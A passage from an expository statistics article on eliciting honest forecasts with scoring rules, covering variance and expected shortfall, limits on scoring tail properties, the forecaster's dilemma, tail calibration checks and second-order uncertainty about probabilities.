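Setting the slope in $m$ to zero gives

$$m=\frac{q+2q(1-q)}{1+4q(1-q)} .$$

For $q=0.1$, the best $m$ is 0.28/1.36 = 0.206, and the best variance report is 0.09 + 0.106² = 0.101. The honest reports are 0.10 and 0.09, but misreporting lowers the expert's expected penalty from 0.148 to 0.132. Moving $m$ towards one half brings the two possible squared distances closer together, so $v$ can be closer to both.

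In general, the best $m$ exceeds the true mean by $2\kappa/(1+4\sigma^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the expected cube of the outcome's deviation from its mean. A symmetric distribution causes no distortion because $\kappa=0$, but the distortion can be very large for a loss with a long upper tail. The second row below uses the yearly loss from the earlier sections, which has a 1% chance of being 100.

| | True mean | Best report of mean | True variance | Best report of variance |
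|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yes/no event | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.09 | 0.101 |
| Yearly loss | 1.09 | 49.9 | 98.9 | 2,479 |

When $m$ is near 50, losses of 0 and 100 are almost equally far from it, so the expert can predict the squared distance nearly perfectly. Giving the variance term less weight reduces the distortion but does not remove it. With a weight of 1/100, the best $m$ for the 10% event is still 0.1014.

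The organiser could instead take $m$ from one expert and ask another for the variance. The second expert's best answer is then their own variance plus the square of the gap between $m$ and their own mean, so it equals their variance only if the two experts agree on the mean. Fissler and colleagues call a property A *conditionally elicitable* with a property B if B is elicitable and A is elicitable among distributions that share a value of B. The variance is conditionally elicitable with the mean. But when one expert reports both numbers, adding the score for the mean to the score for the variance can reward a false mean.

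### Two reports that work

In one sound method, the expert reports the mean $r_1$ and the second moment $r_2$, the expected square of the outcome $y$. The penalty is $(r_1-y)^2+(r_2-y^2)^2$. Both properties are expected values, and each report affects only its own squared-error term, so the expert minimises the expected penalty by reporting honestly. The organiser then computes the variance as $r_2-r_1^2$.

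The second term has a finite expectation only if the outcome's fourth power does. A loss with a tail index of 3 has a finite variance but an infinite expected fourth power, so every report would have an infinite expected penalty. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) shows how to relax the corresponding requirement for a mean by choosing a score without the term that causes it. Here the organiser can subtract $y^4$, which does not depend on the report, leaving the penalty $r_2^2-2r_2y^2$. Its expectation is finite whenever the variance is, and is smallest when $r_2$ equals the true second moment.

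A small error in the reported mean can also cause a large error in the computed variance, because the organiser subtracts the squared mean from a second moment that may be nearly equal to it. Suppose a quantity has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10, so its second moment is 1,000,100. If the expert reports the second moment correctly but gives a mean of 1,001, the computed variance is −1,901. The organiser can avoid this problem by picking a reference value $c$ in advance and asking for the expected values of $Y-c$ and $(Y-c)^2$. With $c=1{,}000$, the same error of 1 in the mean changes the computed variance from 100 to 99. The expert still has the same incentive to be honest because the expert does not choose $c$.

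The Dawid–Sebastiani score asks for the mean and variance directly:

$$\ln v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v} .$$

If the true values are $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, the expected penalty is

$$\ln v+\frac{\sigma^2+(m-\mu)^2}{v} .$$

Whatever $v$ is, the best $m$ is $\mu$. The penalty then becomes $\ln v+\sigma^2/v$, and its slope, $(v-\sigma^2)/v^2$, is negative when $v$ is below $\sigma^2$ and positive when it is above, so the best $v$ is $\sigma^2$. The failed score let the expert gain by making the squared distance more predictable. With this score, only the expected squared distance matters, and a false mean can only increase it.

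This score requires a finite variance above zero. Up to constants, it is the logarithmic score for a normal distribution, but its derivation doesn't depend on the distribution's shape, so it also works for skewed losses. An expert who is certain of the outcome would report a variance of zero and could get an infinitely good score, so an organiser has to set a minimum for $v$.

Both methods assume that the expert cares only about the average penalty, which is a strong assumption when losses are rare. In the yearly example, an honest expert's Dawid–Sebastiani penalty is about 4.6 in 99 years out of 100 and 103.5 in the other. Suppose a rival puts the chance of the large loss at 0.1% instead of 1%, raises the chance of 0 to match, and so reports a mean of 0.19 and a variance of 10.1. The rival's penalty is about 2.3 in ordinary years and 993 in a year with the large loss. The honest expert's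 average penalty is lower, at 5.6 against 12.2, but the honest expert has the higher total penalty until a large loss occurs.

Another route is to compute the variance from elicited quantiles, which requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Scoring a variance against two outcomes

The level-set argument assumes that the organiser scores each report against a single outcome. With two outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, a single report is enough. If they are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected value of $(Y_1-Y_2)^2$ is twice the variance. Half the squared difference therefore has the variance as its expectation, and the organiser can use

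$$\Big(v-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\Big)^2 .$$

The losses in two independent years are, in either order, 0 and 100 with probability 1.8%, 1 and 100 with probability 0.18%, and 0 and 1 with probability 16.2%. Half the squared difference between the two losses is 5,000, 4,900.5 and 0.5 in these three cases. Weighted by their probabilities, these values sum to 90 + 8.82 + 0.08 = 98.9, the variance of the yearly loss.

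*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies scores of this kind and suggests replicated experiments and engineering design as settings where organisers can obtain suitable pairs. It also explains that if the outcomes are not independent, the score measures half the expected squared difference between them. Suppose an expert thinks that a fair coin has already settled whether the outcome will be 0 in both years or 1 in both. Each year's outcome has a variance of 1/4, but the two outcomes never differ, so the expert's best report is 0. The score misses all uncertainty that affects both outcomes alike. An organiser who pays experts based on the flood losses of two neighbouring towns in the same year would get too small a variance if one storm could hit both.

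This also shows why the two-outcome score does not contradict the theorem. Mixing "0 in both years" with "1 in both years" gives two outcomes that always match, while two independent tosses of a fair coin differ half the time. The mixture is therefore outside the class of beliefs for which the score is guaranteed to recover a variance.

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, propose the same rule for quantities with known upper and lower bounds, and add a version for experts who dislike gambling. They prove that no fixed schedule of money payments can elicit even a mean or a probability when the organiser does not know the expert's attitude to risk. They instead offer the expert a chance of winning a fixed prize, and the chance is higher when the penalty is smaller. An expert who maximises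 expected utility wants the highest chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Whether real people respond this way is disputed. Schlag and van der Weele cite one experimental study that casts doubt on this and more recent ones that find some improvement.

Rewarding experts with a chance of a prize also weakens the incentive to report honestly when the possible range is wide. If the loss lies between 0 and 100, the largest possible penalty is 5,000², or 25 million. Honestly reporting a variance of 98.9 for the yearly loss gives the expert a 98.07% chance of the prize, and reporting 0 lowers that chance by only 0.04 percentage points. With a prize of 1,000 euros, reporting 0 reduces the expert's expected winnings by about 39 cents.

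A second outcome also makes it possible to elicit how unsure an expert is about a probability, which is different from the variance of the outcome itself. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) consider a regulator that asks a drug company what fraction of patients a new drug helps. The company is unsure of this fraction, $\theta$, and the regulator can run only a few trials of its own. One patient's result is enough for the regulator to elicit the mean of $\theta$. A second patient's result lets it elicit the variance of $\theta$ too, because the chance that both patients respond is the expected value of $\theta^2$.

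This separates the two experts from the first section, who both gave a 1% chance but differed in how sure they were. For two events that share an unknown rate and are otherwise independent, the less certain expert puts the chance that both happen at about 1 in 5,050, and the more certain one at about 1 in 9,100. Azrieli and colleagues show that no finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median or the mode of $\theta$. The chances of the possible results from $n$ trials depend only on the expected values of $\theta,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^n$, and beliefs with different medians can have the same $n$ expected values.

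### How many reports a property needs

*Elicitation complexity* is the smallest number of elicitable reports from which an organiser can compute a property. The organiser can compute the variance from the mean and second moment, so its complexity is at most two. The variance fails the level-set test, but this does not prove that its complexity is exactly two. The square of the mean also fails the test, because it is 1 for a forecast certain of −1 and for a forecast certain of 1, but 0 for an even mixture of the two. Yet its complexity is one, because the organiser can ask for the mean and square it.

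Frongillo and Kash point out that the definition needs some restriction to be useful. In principle, the endless digits of one real number can encode an entire distribution. An expert could report that number, and the organiser could decode it and apply a proper scoring rule, so every property would have a complexity of one. To exclude this, Frongillo and Kash require reports to be *identifiable*, meaning that linear equations in the probabilities define each level set, with one equation for each number reported. For the mean, the equation for the value $r$ is $\mathbb{E}[Y-r]=0$.

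With this restriction, eliciting the variance requires two reports. Suppose one identifiable report $R$ were enough. Then any two distributions with the same value of $R$ would have the same variance, and by the level-set theorem so would all their mixtures. But if their means differed, a mixture would have a larger variance, by the mixture formula. So distributions with the same $R$ must also have the same mean.

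A small example shows why a single number cannot carry this much information. Suppose the outcome is −1, 0 or 1. The possible distributions form a triangle, with certainty of each value at a corner. Fixing the mean gives one linear equation, which cuts a line across the triangle, so the level sets of the mean are parallel line segments. Each level set of $R$ also comes from one such equation and must lie inside one of those segments. Where both are full segments, they are the same. On the segment with mean 0, the outcome is certainly 0 at one end, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability at the other. The variance rises from 0 to 1 along this segment, but $R$ would have to stay the same. Frongillo and Kash prove the general result for any sufficiently rich class of distributions, such as one that contains all finite mixtures of normal distributions.

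Using more outcomes per score can reduce the number of reports needed, sometimes greatly. Suppose accidents have ten possible causes and an organiser wants the chance that two independent accidents share a cause. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that with one outcome per score, no method needs fewer reports than asking for the whole distribution, which here takes nine. With two outcomes, one report is enough, because the organiser can ask for the chance of a match and score it against whether the two causes matched. But even with two outcomes, the expected fourth power of the distance from the mean cannot be scored from a single report.

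### Expected shortfall needs its quantile

Expected shortfall, taken here as the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, also fails the level-set test. A certain loss of 1 has a shortfall of 1. A loss of 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4 has the same shortfall, because its worst half is half 2s and half 0s. The even mixture of the two gives 0 with probability 3/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/8. Its worst half contains all the 2s and three quarters of the 1s, so its shortfall is (1/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 1)/(1/2) = 1.25.

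The repair follows the same pattern as for the variance, which is the smallest expected squared error that any report can achieve. For a quantile level $\tau$, expected shortfall is the smallest expected value that any $q$ can achieve of

$$X_q(y)=q+\frac{\max(y-q,0)}{1-\tau},$$

and the $\tau$ quantile achieves it. Frongillo and Kash prove that whenever a property is such a minimum, a score can elicit it together with the report that attains it. For positive losses, one such score for a quantile $q$ and a shortfall $s$ is

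$$\ln s+\frac{X_q(y)}{s} .$$

The true quantile minimises the expected value of the fraction for any $s$, and the best $s$ is then the true shortfall, by the same calculation as for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Fissler and Ziegel introduced the family of joint scores that includes this one in 2016. The score requires a finite mean loss.

The yearly loss has a 95% quantile of 1 and an expected shortfall of 20.8. With $q=1$, $X_q$ is 1 in ordinary years and 1,981 when the loss is 100, so its mean is 20.8. Honest reports give an expected penalty of 4.0, while a shortfall report of 2 raises it to 11.1. Wang and Wei find in *Risk Functionals With Convex Level Sets* that, under a continuity assumption, expected shortfall is the only measure in a broad class of risk measures that is jointly elicitable with the quantile at the same level.

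### The dispute over backtesting

Banks and their regulators backtest risk estimates by checking them against later losses. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was considering a move from value at risk to expected shortfall. Gneiting's proof that expected shortfall is not elicitable therefore seemed to be a practical objection to the move. He had suggested that non-elicitability might explain why so few researchers had evaluated shortfall forecasts.

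Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, argue that banks should use the median of the worst losses instead of their average. For the worst 5% of losses, this *median shortfall* is the 97.5% quantile, so the pinball loss can score it. For the yearly loss, however, that quantile is 1, and the possible loss of 100 does not affect it. Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can hide extreme losses too. If the worst loss in the example were 1,000 with a chance of 0.1%, and the chance of 0 rose to match, the expected shortfall would barely change, from 20.8 to 21.0. This is a fair point, but expected shortfall at least responds when a loss becomes larger at the same probability.

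Ziegel examines a different substitute, the expectile. Value at risk can make a combined portfolio look riskier than the sum of its parts, which *coherent* risk measures never do. Expectiles are the only elicitable measures that are coherent and depend only on the loss distribution. An expectile minimises a squared error that weights losses above and below the report differently. With a weight of 95% above and 5% below, the expectile of the yearly loss is 16.2. It responds to the loss of 100 but is hard to explain. It is the level at which the average amount by which losses fall short of it is 19 times the average amount by which they exceed it.

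Much of the dispute is about what backtesting has to achieve. Ziegel acknowledges that tests of shortfall forecasts already existed, but objects that they could not rank competing methods. Testing a single method requires only a quantity that averages zero when the forecast is right. If a bank reports a quantile $q$ and a shortfall $s$, a regulator can check whether $X_q(y)-s$ averages zero over many periods. An incorrect $q$ can only raise the expected value of $X_q$, so a bank cannot use a false quantile to make an understated shortfall look adequate on average.

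Fissler and Ziegel's joint score can also rank forecasts, but it ranks the quantile and shortfall together. Suppose one bank reports the correct quantile of 1 for the yearly loss and a shortfall of 15, which is 28% too low. Another reports the correct shortfall of 20.8 but a quantile of 10. Under the joint score above, the first bank's expected penalty is 4.09 and the second's is 4.38. The first bank ranks higher because its quantile is right, even though it understates the shortfall, so a regulator who cares only about the shortfall cannot rely on the joint ranking.

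## What no score can detect in the far tail

An organiser can recover a variance or an expected shortfall by asking for one more number. Further questions do not help to recover the *upper endpoint*, which is the largest value the quantity can take, or the tail index α from the first section, which describes how fast the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks as $x$ grows.

### Why a worst case cannot be scored

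Suppose an expert is almost certain that next year's loss follows the distribution used so far, whose largest value is 100, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that a different distribution applies, under which the loss could reach 1,000. The largest possible loss is then 1,000, as it would be if that chance were one in two or one in a trillion. Similarly, a mixture of a loss distribution with tail index 3 and one with tail index 1.5 has tail index 1.5 for any positive weights, because the fatter tail accounts for nearly all the probability of sufficiently large losses.

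In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb call a property a *max-functional* if its value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of its values for those two distributions. The upper endpoint is a max-functional. The tail index of a mixture is instead the smaller of the two values, and the results for max-functionals hold for it with the direction reversed.

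These properties pass the level-set test, since mixing two distributions with the same endpoint leaves the endpoint unchanged. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore use a different proof. Let $F_0$ have endpoint 100 and $F_1$ have endpoint 1,000, and suppose some score $S$ makes the true endpoint the only best report. Let $F_\lambda$ follow $F_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $F_0$ otherwise, and compare the two reports:

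$$D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda}S(100,Y)-\mathbb{E}_{F_\lambda}S(1000,Y).$$

$D$ is negative at $\lambda=0$, where the correct report is 100, and positive at $\lambda=1$, where the correct report is 1,000. Expected penalties under a mixture are weighted averages, so $D$ is linear in $\lambda$ and equals zero for some $\lambda$ in between. Both reports have the same expected penalty under that mixture. But the mixture's true endpoint is 1,000, so reporting 1,000 should have a strictly smaller expected penalty than reporting 100. This is a contradiction, so no such score can exist.

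The proof requires only two distributions with different values of the property, whose mixtures all have one of those two values. It therefore also rules out a score for whether the expert's distribution has an infinite mean, or for any other question that sorts distributions into a finite number of classes. The proof does not apply to a question about which of five causes is most likely, because at the mixture where the answer changes, two causes are equally likely and both answers are correct.

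Extra questions could help only if a formula could convert the answers into an endpoint. Suppose each answer is elicitable on its own and changes continuously with the mixing weight $\lambda$, and the possible answers fill some region rather than a thin line or surface. For example, as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the mean passes through every value between the means of $F_0$ and $F_1$, while the endpoint stays at 1,000 for every $\lambda$ above zero. The formula must therefore give the same endpoint for all those means.

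When a formula computes the endpoint from several answers, it must be constant over a whole block of possible answers. Mixing in a tiny weight of a distribution with a larger endpoint raises the true endpoint but keeps the answers inside the block, so the formula still gives the old endpoint. If endpoints have no attainable maximum, this contradiction always arises, and the elicitation complexity is infinite. If some distribution attains the maximum, Brehmer and Strokorb get the same result by requiring the set of possible answers to exclude its boundary points.

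Scores work better for measures that start from a stated quantile. Fissler and colleagues show that if a property is elicitable and its score meets a further condition, the same property of the distribution beyond a quantile is elicitable together with that quantile. This result covers expected shortfall and the expectile beyond the quantile.

### Asking an expert for the worst possible value

An organiser who asks for "the worst possible loss" is asking for the upper endpoint of the expert's distribution. Suppose the expert's penalty is 1 for each unit of the reported worst case, plus 1,000 for each unit by which the actual loss exceeds it. This works like the pinball loss for the 99.9% quantile, so the expert reports that quantile. An expert whose 99.9% quantile is 100 would answer 100, even if they saw one chance in a million of a loss of up to 1,000. A heavier penalty for exceeding the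 report moves the answer to a higher quantile, but there will always be some expert who gives losses near their true worst case too small a chance to report it.

Even an honest answer about the worst possible outcome would often be useless. If asked for the highest possible death toll, an expert who cannot rule out a pandemic that kills everyone should give the world's population, whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The organiser should put the probability into the question, for example by asking which death toll has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, so that the pinball loss can reward an honest answer. Panel protocols that ask for a "highest plausible value" should state a probability for the same reason.

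### A full distribution can hide the same error

An expert who reports a whole distribution also reports its endpoint and tail index, so a proper scoring rule might seem able to check them. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $H$ one with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda H$. If $F_\lambda$ were true, reporting it would do at least as well as reporting $G$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_G S(F_\lambda,Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_H S(F_\lambda,Y)\le(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_G S(G,Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_H S(G,Y).$$

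If $H$ were true, no report would beat $H$, so the inequality still holds with $\mathbb{E}_H S(H,Y)$ in place of $\mathbb{E}_H S(F_\lambda,Y)$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_G S(F_\lambda,Y)-\mathbb{E}_G S(G,Y)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[\mathbb{E}_H S(G,Y)-\mathbb{E}_H S(H,Y)\big].$$

The left side is how much worse the expected score gets when a forecaster reports $F_\lambda$ and $G$ is true. If the bracket is finite, this difference goes to zero with $\lambda$, but $F_\lambda$ keeps the heavy tail of $H$ for every positive $\lambda$. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues had found this weakness in weighted versions of the CRPS, the score that adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (2019). Brehmer and Strokorb extended the result to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores.

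Suppose $G$ is the yearly loss, with its 1% chance of 100, and a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000. The forecast mean rises from 1.09 to 2.09, but the expected CRPS, which was 1.07, rises by only 0.000001, and the expected logarithmic score rises by about the same amount.

The CRPS penalizes the opposite mistake just as lightly. If the one-in-a-million chance is real and the forecaster leaves it out, the expected penalty is again 0.000001. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the forecaster rules the loss out and it happens, but the expected penalty for saying one in a billion is only 0.000006.

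Two distributions are *tail equivalent* if they share an upper endpoint and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding $x$ converges to a positive, finite number as $x$ approaches that endpoint. This is a loose standard, since a forecast that gets every far-tail probability wrong by a factor of ten still meets it. Yet no proper scoring rule can guarantee a noticeable penalty for a forecast that fails it.

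Using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) consider a collection of proper scores in which at least one always penalises a forecast with too heavy a tail by some fixed amount. They prove that the penalties for a forecast with too light a tail would then have no upper limit. The collection could distinguish correct tails from incorrect ones but couldn't rank the incorrect ones.

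The probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is still elicitable. In the theorem, the penalty becomes negligible as $\lambda$ shrinks, but the forecast also becomes nearly right at every threshold, because no tail probability is off by more than $\lambda$. An error of fixed size, such as reporting 0.1% instead of 1%, always worsens the expected score by a definite amount if the score is strictly proper. Brehmer and Strokorb add that analysts mostly use the tail index to extrapolate to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, both of which have workable scores.

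An organiser who assumes a shape for the tail can compute a tail index from the answers to ordinary questions. If the chance of exceeding $x$ is exactly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ beyond 10, answers of 1% for exceeding 10 and 0.1% for exceeding 100 imply α = 1. The theorem doesn't apply here because a mixture of two such tails with different α does not have this exact form. However, every probability beyond 100 then comes from the organiser's assumption rather than the expert's belief.

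### The forecaster's dilemma

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards exaggeration. If we score forecasts only in years with a loss above 10, the Brier penalty for a reported tail probability $p$ is always $(1-p)^2$, so the best report is 100%, whatever the expert believes.

In general, if an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the expert does best by reporting a density proportional to $w(y)$ times the density they believe (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*). Public judgment can also give some outcomes more weight than others. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists were later acquitted.

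Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean. Another, the "extremist", also knew it but always added 2.5 to it.

| Average penalty | Informed forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all cases | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 1.61 |
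| CRPS, all cases | 0.46 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The ranking does not reverse when outcomes are highly predictable, because the informed forecaster then sees most extremes coming.

Real forecasts show the same effect. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. For inflation one quarter ahead, a model with changing volatility had a better average CRPS than a simpler model with constant volatility (0.143 against 0.167). But on the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model scored better (0.214 against 0.236). All four models also appeared to predict inflation in those quarters better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

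Retailers make the same mistake when they check demand forecasts only for days when the strawberries sold out by noon. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even calibrated forecasts look too low on such days. Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids this problem. An organiser can check how often disasters followed forecasts of a 10% chance, but should not judge forecasters only on the disasters.

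### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

An organiser who cares most about extremes can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

Setting $w$ to 1 above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it keeps only the Brier scores for thresholds above $r$. Years without a large loss still count, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of one scores worse in those years, and the score is proper. With $r$ at 1.64, the start of the highest 5% of outcomes, the informed forecaster in the simulation scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

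Weighting doesn't make a small tail error much easier to detect. If the score for the yearly loss counts only thresholds above 10, reporting a 0.1% chance of losing 100 instead of the correct 1% raises the expected penalty from 0.891 to 0.898. That 0.8% increase is almost the same as under the ordinary CRPS.

Very high thresholds can also favour the worse forecast. If no outcome in the sample exceeds $r$, each weighted CRPS penalty equals $\int_r^\infty(1-F(z))^2dz$, which is smallest for the forecaster who gives the least probability to outcomes above $r$. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a fat upper tail and compared a normal forecast with an even mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score. As the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted CRPS stopped favouring the mixture and more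 often favoured the normal distribution.

Opposite errors can also receive the same score. Taillardat and colleagues derive a formula for the expected CRPS when both the loss and the forecast have Pareto tails, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as a power of $x$. In one of their cases, the true chance is $(1+x/10)^{-10}$. Applying their formula to two wrong exponents gives:

| Exponent in the forecast | Chance of exceeding 10 | 99% quantile | Expected CRPS |
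|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 1 in 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.585 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.6 | 0.678 |
| 6.12 | 1 in 70 | 11.2 | 0.678 |

The CRPS gives the same score to a forecaster who understates the chance of exceeding 10 a thousandfold and one who overstates it about fifteenfold. Taillardat and colleagues also find that changing the threshold in the weighted CRPS can change how forecasters rank. Forecasters could therefore publish only the thresholds at which they win, so an organiser should fix the weights before seeing any outcomes.

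### Checking calibration in the tail

Allen and colleagues propose checking tail forecasts directly instead of relying on an average score. They choose a high threshold $t$. To check *occurrence*, they divide the number of outcomes above $t$ by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. This ratio should approach 1 as $t$ rises. To check *severity*, they take each outcome above $t$ and calculate how much of the forecast's probability above $t$ lies between $t$ and that outcome, as a share. These shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tails are too light.

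Ordinary calibration does not guarantee *tail calibration*. Suppose an outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster announces at random either an even spread from −1 to 1 or an even spread from 0 to 2. The errors cancel at every quantile, so the outcome falls below the forecast median half the time, for example. But the forecaster's average probability that the outcome exceeds 0.9 is 30%, when the true probability is 10%.

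Allen and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tails were clearly too light. The diagnostic plots supported the other version.

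The formal tests gave less clear results. At 15 mm of rain, the extreme-value version passed the severity test (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the occurrence test at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04). At 10 mm, it passed the occurrence test (p = 0.13) but failed the severity test (p = 0.01). These tests assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful for nearby stations on the same day.

Model builders can use such checks during training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the average score that the model minimises.

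For human experts, the difficulty is having too little data. Only about 0.5% of the rainfall observations exceeded 15 mm, but that was still roughly 400 cases. A panel that answers twenty questions would probably see no outcomes that rare. Even a large sample tests only the thresholds that outcomes have exceeded. The method also doesn't rank two forecasters who both fail.

### The dispute over yes/no forecasts

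Taleb and Tetlock, each with co-authors, disagree about whether skill at yes/no forecasts helps with tail risk. Consider a loss that exceeds any $x\ge1$ with probability $x^{-\alpha}$. By the formula for expected harm in the first section, losses above $K$ contribute

$$K\cdot K^{-\alpha}+\int_K^\infty x^{-\alpha}\,dx=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,K^{1-\alpha}$$

to the mean when α is above 1. At $K=100$ this gives:

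| Tail index α | Chance of exceeding 100 | Average loss above 100 | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10% | 300 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.63% | 1,100 | 6.94 |
| 1.01 | 0.95% | 10,100 | 96.5 |

Lowering the index from 1.5 to 1.1 multiplies the probability by about 6 and the contribution by about 23. Lowering it further to 1.01 multiplies the probability by only 1.5 but the contribution by 14.

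Taleb and colleagues' central argument is that errors in a probability are limited, because it lies between 0 and 1, while errors in the harm are not. The probability and the harm can even move in opposite directions. If the chance of the large yearly loss halves to 0.5% while its size grows from 100 to 1,000, its contribution to the mean rises from 1 to 5. A forecaster with an excellent record on the probability would report only that the loss had become less likely.

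Taleb and colleagues also object that a verbal event such as "a war" may mean 200 casualties or a million. They show that modest uncertainty about a probability can become unlimited uncertainty about the corresponding size. Suppose the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x$, so that a probability of 1% corresponds to a size of 100. The first section described two experts who both said 1%, with standard deviations of about 1 and 0.3 percentage points. The average size is 111 for the more certain expert but infinite for the other, because probabilities close to zero correspond to enormous sizes. This objection is strong against vaguely worded questions but much weaker against questions with a fixed numerical threshold.

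Tetlock and his co-authors call the choice between yes/no forecasts and full distributions a false dichotomy, and there is a good case for this. In the table, the probability rises along with the harm, and a sixfold rise would be a useful warning. The formula for expected harm uses only thresholds and tail probabilities, so an organiser can estimate it from yes/no questions at several thresholds, each with a proper score. Taleb and colleagues want risk managers to work from the shape of the tail instead, but no score can reward an expert for an honest tail index. To find that shape, Taleb and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, which needs either a record of past extremes or an assumption.

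Yes/no questions still don't show how losses are distributed above the highest threshold. With an index of 1.5, losses above 1,000,000 contribute 1% of the expected harm from all losses above 100. With an index of 1.1 they contribute 40%, so even with questions at thresholds up to 1,000,000, much of the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the tail. If the harm has a maximum, such as a country's population, and the questions cover the range up to it, the answers set upper and lower bounds on the expected harm without that assumption, because the chance of exceeding $x$ never rises with $x$. Those bounds are only as good as the forecasts of very small probabilities used to calculate them, and tournament records provide little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

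## One-off events and questions that may never resolve

A question about a single event gives the organiser at most one outcome to score. Suppose an expert gives a new dam a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and adds that the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. After ten years the organiser can score the 5%, but cannot tell from any score whether the expert reported the range honestly.

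### What a range around a probability means

If an expert gives a range around a 5% probability for a yes/no event, the range must describe the expert's doubt about the 5% itself, called second-order uncertainty. It cannot describe the spread of the outcome, because the 5% already determines the variance, $p(1-p)$.

Compare two experts. One is sure that the chance is 5%. The other thinks it is either 0.1% or 9.9%, with equal probability, because she does not know whether the builder used sound concrete. Her overall chance of failure is also 5%. Whatever the experts report, whether a number, a range or a whole distribution, write $S(r,1)$ for the penalty on report $r$ if the dam fails and $S(r,0)$ if it does not. Both experts then expect a penalty of

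$$0.05\,S(r,1)+0.95\,S(r,0).$$

Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other.

More outcomes can separate them, as with the two-outcome scores described earlier. Suppose the same builder used the same concrete in other dams, and these dams share one unknown chance of failure but are otherwise independent.

| | Sure of 5% | 0.1% or 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| One dam fails | 5% | 5% |
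| Both of two dams fail | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| A second dam fails, if the first did | 5% | 9.8% |
| The next dam fails, if ten others did not | 5% | 2.7% |
| At least one of twenty dams fails | 64% | 45% |

A question about the second row gives only a very weak incentive. If the organiser pays 1,000 euros minus 1,000 times the Brier penalty, the doubtful expert loses less than one cent on average by reporting 0.25% instead of 0.49%. A question about the third row gives a stronger incentive. The organiser can ask for the chance that the second dam fails if the first does, and score the answer only if the first one fails. Reporting 5% instead of 9.8% then costs her about 12 cents on average. Neither question can be used for an event unless another event shares its unknown probability.

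### The general impossibility result

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they trained models to output a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the penalties then in use did not reward a model for representing its own uncertainty faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they asked whether any penalty could.

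Let $Q$ be the second-order distribution that the expert believes, $R$ the one reported, and $L(R,y)$ the penalty after outcome $y$. The expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\,L(R,Y).$$

For a yes/no event this equals $m\,L(R,1)+(1-m)\,L(R,0)$, where $m$ is the average probability under $Q$. It depends on $Q$ only through $m$, so all beliefs with the same average have the same best reports. A strictly proper score is therefore impossible, without any further conditions.

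Bengs and colleagues claim something stronger, that under certain conditions the score cannot even be proper. They consider penalties that are always finite, and their theorem has two cases. For a yes/no event these are:

- The penalty changes almost continuously with the report, and for each outcome one report gets a smaller penalty than another exactly when it gives that outcome a higher average probability.
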